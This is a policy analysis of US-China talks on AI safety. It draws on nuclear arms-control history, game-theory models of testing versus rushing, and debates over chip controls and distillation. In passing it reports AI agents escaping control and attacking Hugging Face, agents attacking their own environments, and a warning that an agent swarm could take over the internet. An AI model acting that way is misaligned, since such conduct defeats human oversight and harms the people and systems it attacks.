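Nuclear testing is probably the best example of technical talks that grew into wider negotiations. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how one country could detect another's nuclear tests. Diplomats began negotiating a ban that autumn. More than four years later, they were still arguing about inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered three.

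The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 changed the politics of nuclear negotiations. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, the kind that seemed to require inspectors. More than 100 other countries eventually joined it. Over the next nine years the two powers also agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, on warnings about nuclear accidents, and on limits to missiles and missile defences.

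McGuire credits the Cuban missile crisis for the 1963 test ban, and he is right that nuclear negotiations had produced nothing substantive before the crisis. It gave the leaders a reason to sign. But the negotiators could hardly have finished the treaty in under two weeks in Moscow that July without the earlier years of failed talks, which had shown them which tests each country could detect from outside the other's territory.

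China refused to join the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty and tested its first bomb the following year. Chinese leaders saw the treaty as a deal between two countries that already had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep others from getting them. McGuire adds that China has never been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, so its leaders lack the fear that drove American and Soviet negotiators.

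Some talks between the United States and China have not led to wider cooperation. Officers from the two militaries have discussed safety at sea under a 1998 agreement, with interruptions, but wider arms control has never followed. In November 2023 the two governments held their first talks on nuclear arms control in years, which China suspended in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Biden and Xi nevertheless issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons four months later, while those talks were still suspended.

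An agreement can spread quickly to other countries and still fail. In September 2015, after the Obama administration had prepared sanctions, Xi and Obama promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The G20 adopted the same principle within two months. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

So far, AI diplomacy fits McGuire's account better than the gateway account. The Geneva talks of 2024 led to no second round, and the dialogue resumed after Mythos alarmed both governments. Two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Bessent proposed a channel for incidents. According to Fudan University, observers widely took the nuclear statement of November 2024 as a sign that the AI dialogue could extend to broader strategic matters, but the dialogue stalled within months. Talks seem to help governments turn a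 shock into cooperation, but there is much less evidence that they can produce cooperation without one.

### A game of testing and rushing

A small game shows why informed people disagree about how much talks can achieve. Two countries each have a new AI model and must decide whether to test it thoroughly before release or rush it out. The payoffs, which are invented, are 4 for each country if both test and 2 for each if both rush. If only one tests, the country that rushes gets 3 and the tester gets 1, because it falls behind and still faces the dangers of its rival's untested model.

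Let p be the chance that the other country tests. Then:

expected payoff from testing = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

expected payoff from rushing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

A country does at least as well by testing as by rushing when 1 + 3p is at least 2 + p, so p, the probability that the other country tests, must be at least one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Each country prefers to test if the other does, and rushes only because it fears that the other will rush.

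Information can therefore change the outcome even without a treaty or inspections. An American government that puts the chance of Chinese testing at 40 percent expects a payoff of 2.2 from testing and 2.4 from rushing, so it rushes. If talks raise its estimate to 60 percent, it expects 2.8 from testing and 2.6 from rushing, so it tests.

If the lone rusher's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because whoever releases first wins a lasting military or commercial advantage, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is always 1 more than testing. Even a country that is certain its rival will test has just as much reason to rush, so better information doesn't help. Only a penalty would change that. If a rusher is detected with probability d and then loses F, testing is the better choice once d × F exceeds 1. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must be greater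 than 2, and with no chance of detection, no penalty is large enough.

Finally, suppose that the lone tester and the lone rusher both get 3. Testing is worth 3 + p and rushing 2 + p, so testing is always the better choice. A country might be in this position if its own untested model is the main threat to it. It would test even without a deal, although it would still be better off if its rival tested too.

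| Situation | Both test | Lone tester | Lone rusher | Both rush | When testing pays | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fears being left behind | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | If the other tests with probability of at least one half | Information |
| Winning the race is worth the risk | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | Never | Enforcement |
| Testing mostly protects the tester | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Always | No deal needed |

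Cooperation is easier when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated. Companies release new models every few months, so a country that rushes today can expect its rival to rush next time. Suppose each country tests until it catches the other rushing, and then rushes in every later round. A country that rushes first gains 1 in that round, because it gets 5 instead of 4, but loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 4. If a country values each round at a fraction w of the one before, testing is at least as good as rushing when 2w/(1 − w) is at least 1, which means w is at least one third. Even fairly impatient governments could therefore keep testing, provided each can see what the other did and neither thinks that winning a single round could end the contest.

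Shared information also has to be reassuring if it is to encourage cooperation. In the stag hunt, an honest report that Chinese laboratories rarely test for loss of control would lower the American estimate of p and encourage rushing. Such a report is a real possibility, since most Chinese laboratories have published little testing. American officials would face the same problem if they had to explain how OpenAI's agents got out.

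Which situation applies probably depends on how much a precaution burdens developers. A week of testing for hacking ability is a small burden, and learning, as MiniMax did, that its agents attack their own surroundings is worth a week to any company. Delaying the training of the next model by a year is a much larger burden. The same two governments could be in the bottom row of the table for the week of testing and in the middle row for the year's delay, so advocates who have tests in mind and sceptics who have limits in mind can both be right.

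Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a reason to think that the United States would lose little by testing its models even if China did not, because by the essay's simplest measure it has ten times as much computing power. *America First*, a Substack essay, adds that some releases by foreign laboratories may depend on abilities that American companies have already made public. If so, an agreement among American laboratories alone could slow frontier AI development and keep their lead. *America First* admits that this is speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on American models.

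### How a lead changes the result

The game treats the two countries as equals, but one is ahead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied unequal races in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each developer's score is its ability minus the precautions it takes. The developer with the highest score wins, and its precautions determine the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing.

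With two developers who know each other's ability, the leader can take precautions of

s = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1, which means complete safety. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the prize that a developer loses if its rival wins safely. If the leader takes more precautions than this, the one behind does better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking.

Suppose complete precautions take 12 months. A developer with a three-month lead over a rival it considers intolerable has time for a quarter of them, so the chance of avoiding disaster is 25 percent. If each developer valued the other's win at half its own, the chance would rise to 50 percent. If the rival is intolerable but the lead is eight months, the chance is 67 percent, and with a lead of a year or more it is 100 percent.

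This supports the case for widening the American lead. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* likewise argues that the greatest danger is a tight race in which each side abandons caution for fear that the other will win. But lowering enmity works just as well in the formula, and talks might do that. The two aims can also conflict, since doubling the lead achieves nothing if the methods used to widen it also double the enmity.

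The developers in the model also cannot attack each other. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late.

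Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger increases as developers learn more about each other's abilities. In their model, two developers that discover they are level both drop all precautions, because neither has a lead that would let it take more care. This complicates a common argument for dialogue. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. By the model's logic, learning how carefully China tests could reduce the danger, while learning how close China has come could increase it. Public benchmarks already show roughly how capable each country's AI models are, but testing inside companies is much harder to see, so officials who want to learn from each other should mostly discuss testing.

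### Sheehan and parallel safety

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" covers two of the three situations in the table. He expects each country to reduce dangers at home "regardless of what the other does", which makes sense if testing mostly protects the country that does it. He also thinks leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume the worst and race harder, as in the stag hunt.

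Sheehan wants talks to build confidence that the other side understands the dangers, without asking anyone to trust its intentions. If a Chinese official says that China takes a risk "very seriously" and tests for it, the Americans can't just take his word for it. But over a long technical conversation, Sheehan argues, they can usually tell whether the Chinese side has put serious thought and work into the problem.

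An official can fully understand a danger and still accept it in order to win. Sheehan responds that understanding is only one piece of evidence, which analysts should combine with a careful assessment of the other country's interests. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and concedes that his approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. It will be insufficient if rushing becomes valuable enough to produce a prisoner's dilemma. Until then, it has the great advantage that neither government has to wait for the other.

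### Technical exchange without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander share Sheehan's approach but narrow the aim further. They want specialists to compare methods for dealing with a short list of dangers, without seeking a treaty or even shared norms. The list covers cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could cripple vital infrastructure. They think defining red lines together is too ambitious for the next phase. The incident channel the presidents announced in September included no red lines, so their forecast has held up well.

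A critic could say that if neither side can offer or ask for anything, the talks contain nothing that might persuade a reluctant government. They can correct a misunderstanding but cannot change what either side gains by rushing AI development.

The best reply is that offering a government chips for caution gives it a reason to exaggerate the dangers of its models, or to delay safety work it would have done anyway until it gets something in return. Sheehan similarly argues that safety work done as "a half-hearted concession" to another country will not succeed. If Chinese officials only want to bargain, he says, the Americans should "walk away".

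### McGuire and maximum pressure

McGuire does not expect Beijing to act in good faith under current conditions. Writing before the May summit, he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States. He argued that its leaders worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists with AI, and therefore use safety talks to seek technology. He believes they will not accept limits as long as they think they can catch up, and would break any they accepted. In the table's terms, he thinks China is in a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody can detect cheating.

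He sees three ways to change this. Washington could let China catch up and hope for the best, wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change minds, or tighten chip controls until the gap is too wide to close. He prefers the last, together with a dialogue limited to safety. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, and that closing loopholes in the controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then have reason to want limits on American AI, and to fear that the United States would use its superior models to catch it cheating.

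The game gives this some support. If a shortage of chips cuts China's payoff from rushing alone from 3 to 2, China will test even if it thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the Americans will test too. And Beijing made its 2015 promise on hacking when it faced possible sanctions.

Nuclear history gives his argument less support. The American lead was greatest in 1946, when the United States alone had the bomb and proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal and built its own bomb. The test ban came while the United States was far ahead, but the two powers agreed to limit their missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had reached rough parity. A country that is far behind may reasonably see a limit as a way to keep it behind.

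Bessent has said that the United States can talk about AI because "we are in the lead". ORF Middle East, a research institute, makes a related objection, that cooperation based on a lead will change whenever the lead does. Chinese officials also became more specific about loss of control in 2026, as their companies drew closer to the frontier, which would be surprising if McGuire's argument were right.

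His best reply is that China can make specific commitments without giving up much. Since May, it has agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, neither of which slows the development of any Chinese model. He also considers the nuclear statement a "class of one", because nuclear launch is the only military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up. According to Bessent, the presidents extended human involvement to military decisions generally at the Shenzhen meeting. If a Chinese official confirmed this, it would be strong evidence against his argument that the nuclear statement is a special case.

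### The Chinese case against containment

Many Chinese officials and commentators say that the United States cannot seek China's cooperation while trying to contain it. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes a report in the state-run Global Times in which three researchers made this case. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, complained that Anthropic's chief executive wants China to help slow AI while calling for restrictions on chips, computing power and models that would widen the American lead.

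The complaint has some logic. In the stag hunt, China gets 4 if both countries test. If containment lowered that to 3.5, because a China that tested would also stay in second place, China should test only if the chance of American testing is at least two-thirds. At 3, it would need to be certain that the United States would test, and below 3 it should always rush. McGuire hopes chip controls will make rushing less rewarding, but they also make mutual caution less rewarding. Reasoning alone can't show which effect is larger.

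The best answer to the Chinese argument is that containment did not prevent cooperation on nuclear risk during the Cold War. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until after the Cold War, and signed every major arms-control agreement with Moscow during that time. However, the Soviet Union did not depend on American parts for its warheads, whereas Chinese companies want American chips for AI, the technology under discussion.

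China's conduct is also milder than its commentators' language. He Lifeng met Bessent in New York twelve days after American agencies had accused Chinese companies of distillation, and Xi received Trump in Shenzhen in the week of new chip restrictions. Xiao herself writes that cooperation should exist "alongside competition". Talks can evidently coexist with containment, but it is less clear whether they still can once China is asked to make concessions.

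### Chip controls

Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander, and McGuire disagree on many points, but all want chip controls kept out of the safety talks. On the Chinese side, by contrast, Fudan University calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue.

Washington has made the separation harder by showing that it will loosen chip export controls for money. In December 2025 Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best. By May the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing. None had reportedly reached China by late May because the Chinese authorities restricted purchases, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*.

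That refusal is some evidence against the idea that Beijing wants AI talks mainly to get chips. Beijing turned down a large number of chips on terms it considered insulting or unsafe, though it may still be holding out for better chips on better terms.

According to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, if controls might be traded away, U.S. allies have less reason to enforce them, and companies keep doing business with China in the hope that Washington will relax them. A government that wants credible controls and useful safety talks therefore has two reasons not to trade one for the other.

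Chip controls affect safety talks even when officials keep them off the agenda, because they affect how far apart the two countries are in AI and what each would gain by rushing. The May summit produced the AI dialogue although chip controls were not a major topic there, according to the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Since Bessent and He handle both trade and AI, a separate safety team with its own calendar would at least let safety meetings go ahead when trade meetings were going badly.

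The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the connection between AI safety and chip controls to 2021 and 2022, when American concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general turned into concern about China in particular. The first sweeping chip controls followed in October 2022. Chinese officials therefore have some reason to associate American talk of AI safety with those controls.

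### The distillation accusations

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the agencies consider distillation a legitimate and useful research technique, but object to its use to take restricted abilities from American models and train competitors.

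The accusation is hard to separate from safety because the list includes most of the Chinese companies whose pledges, tests and release policies matter to the United States. If Washington imposed sanctions on DeepSeek, American testers might find it difficult to work with the only Chinese developer that has published tiers for releasing its weights.

Pressure for penalties is growing. Just Security published a proposal for phased legal measures against distillation. Xiao reports that Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards.

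The two governments have so far kept the dispute separate from the talks, as the New York meeting shows. But CSIS reports that in December 2025 the US administration paused plans to punish China for Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data, partly because officials feared endangering the trade truce. The pause protected the talks, but it also gave Beijing a reason to think that talks can win leniency. It would be cleaner to deal with distillation through the courts and companies' own defences, and to tell the Chinese side in advance that a safety meeting will not affect either.

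If Chinese companies really do depend on distilling American models, slower American progress would slow them too, and the United States would risk less by testing its models even if China did not. This gives the Americans who complain most about distillation a reason to worry less about falling behind.

### Access to American models

In June the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its strongest models. Anthropic had already imposed some limits voluntarily. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who had helped lead the American team in Geneva, represented the company before a Senate committee. He testified that in September 2025 Anthropic became the only frontier company to bar firms anywhere from using its models if they are majority-owned by entities based in restricted countries such as China.

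There is also distrust on the Chinese side. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

Access to models is probably the easiest of these disputes to keep out of the talks. Specialists can compare ways of testing for a dangerous ability while each side uses its own models, and no plan considered here requires an American company to let Chinese engineers use its models. Defence is more difficult, because if an American model finds a serious flaw in software that both countries use, Chinese hospitals and banks need the repair as much as American ones do. They can get the repair without access to the model, but only if someone decides to tell them about it.

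### Amodei's argument

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents can go wrong together. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thought even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

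He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

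China limits how far the plan can go. Bauschard quotes Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei expects projects associated with the Communist Party to run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid. If the technology stays under control, he expects those projects to put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily. By Bauschard's account, Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman derived the same result for a race with full enmity. Open-weight Chinese models are about three months behind, which leaves little time to slow down, so Amodei also asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips and to stop smuggling of the chips and remote access to them.

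China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States seeks technological hegemony. Xiao Qian pointed out to the Global Times that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. She is right that the company would profit from the restrictions it recommends. Anthropic had argued in May, while Trump was in Beijing, that the democracies' main task was to avoid wasting their advantage. The company's commercial interest is a good reason to check its argument carefully, but it does not refute the argument.

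Bauschard argues that a lead in AI matters only if it lets one country do something the other cannot counter, and that a better model does not by itself build drones, power stations or supply chains. He also says Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that the same systems will obey whichever state owns them. If loss of control is the larger danger, an uncontrolled American model is about as bad for Americans as an uncontrolled Chinese one, and enmity in the formula should be lower than Amodei implies.

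The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a plan built around a closed group of states will struggle with verification and legitimacy, since a pathogen or a runaway system would not stop at the group's borders. Amodei could answer that he does want an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he applauded the incident channel and again recommended coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

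Different officials can discuss chip controls, distillation and model access in separate meetings. Amodei's argument can't be separated in this way, because it is a claim about what the United States would lose by being careful while China is not, and every American decision about pace depends on some answer to that. Chinese negotiators could make the argument less persuasive with evidence that their laboratories are also taking precautions. For example, if DeepSeek or Moonshot gave independent testers the same standing access as Amodei's outside evaluators, American officials would have better evidence than a speech for estimating p.
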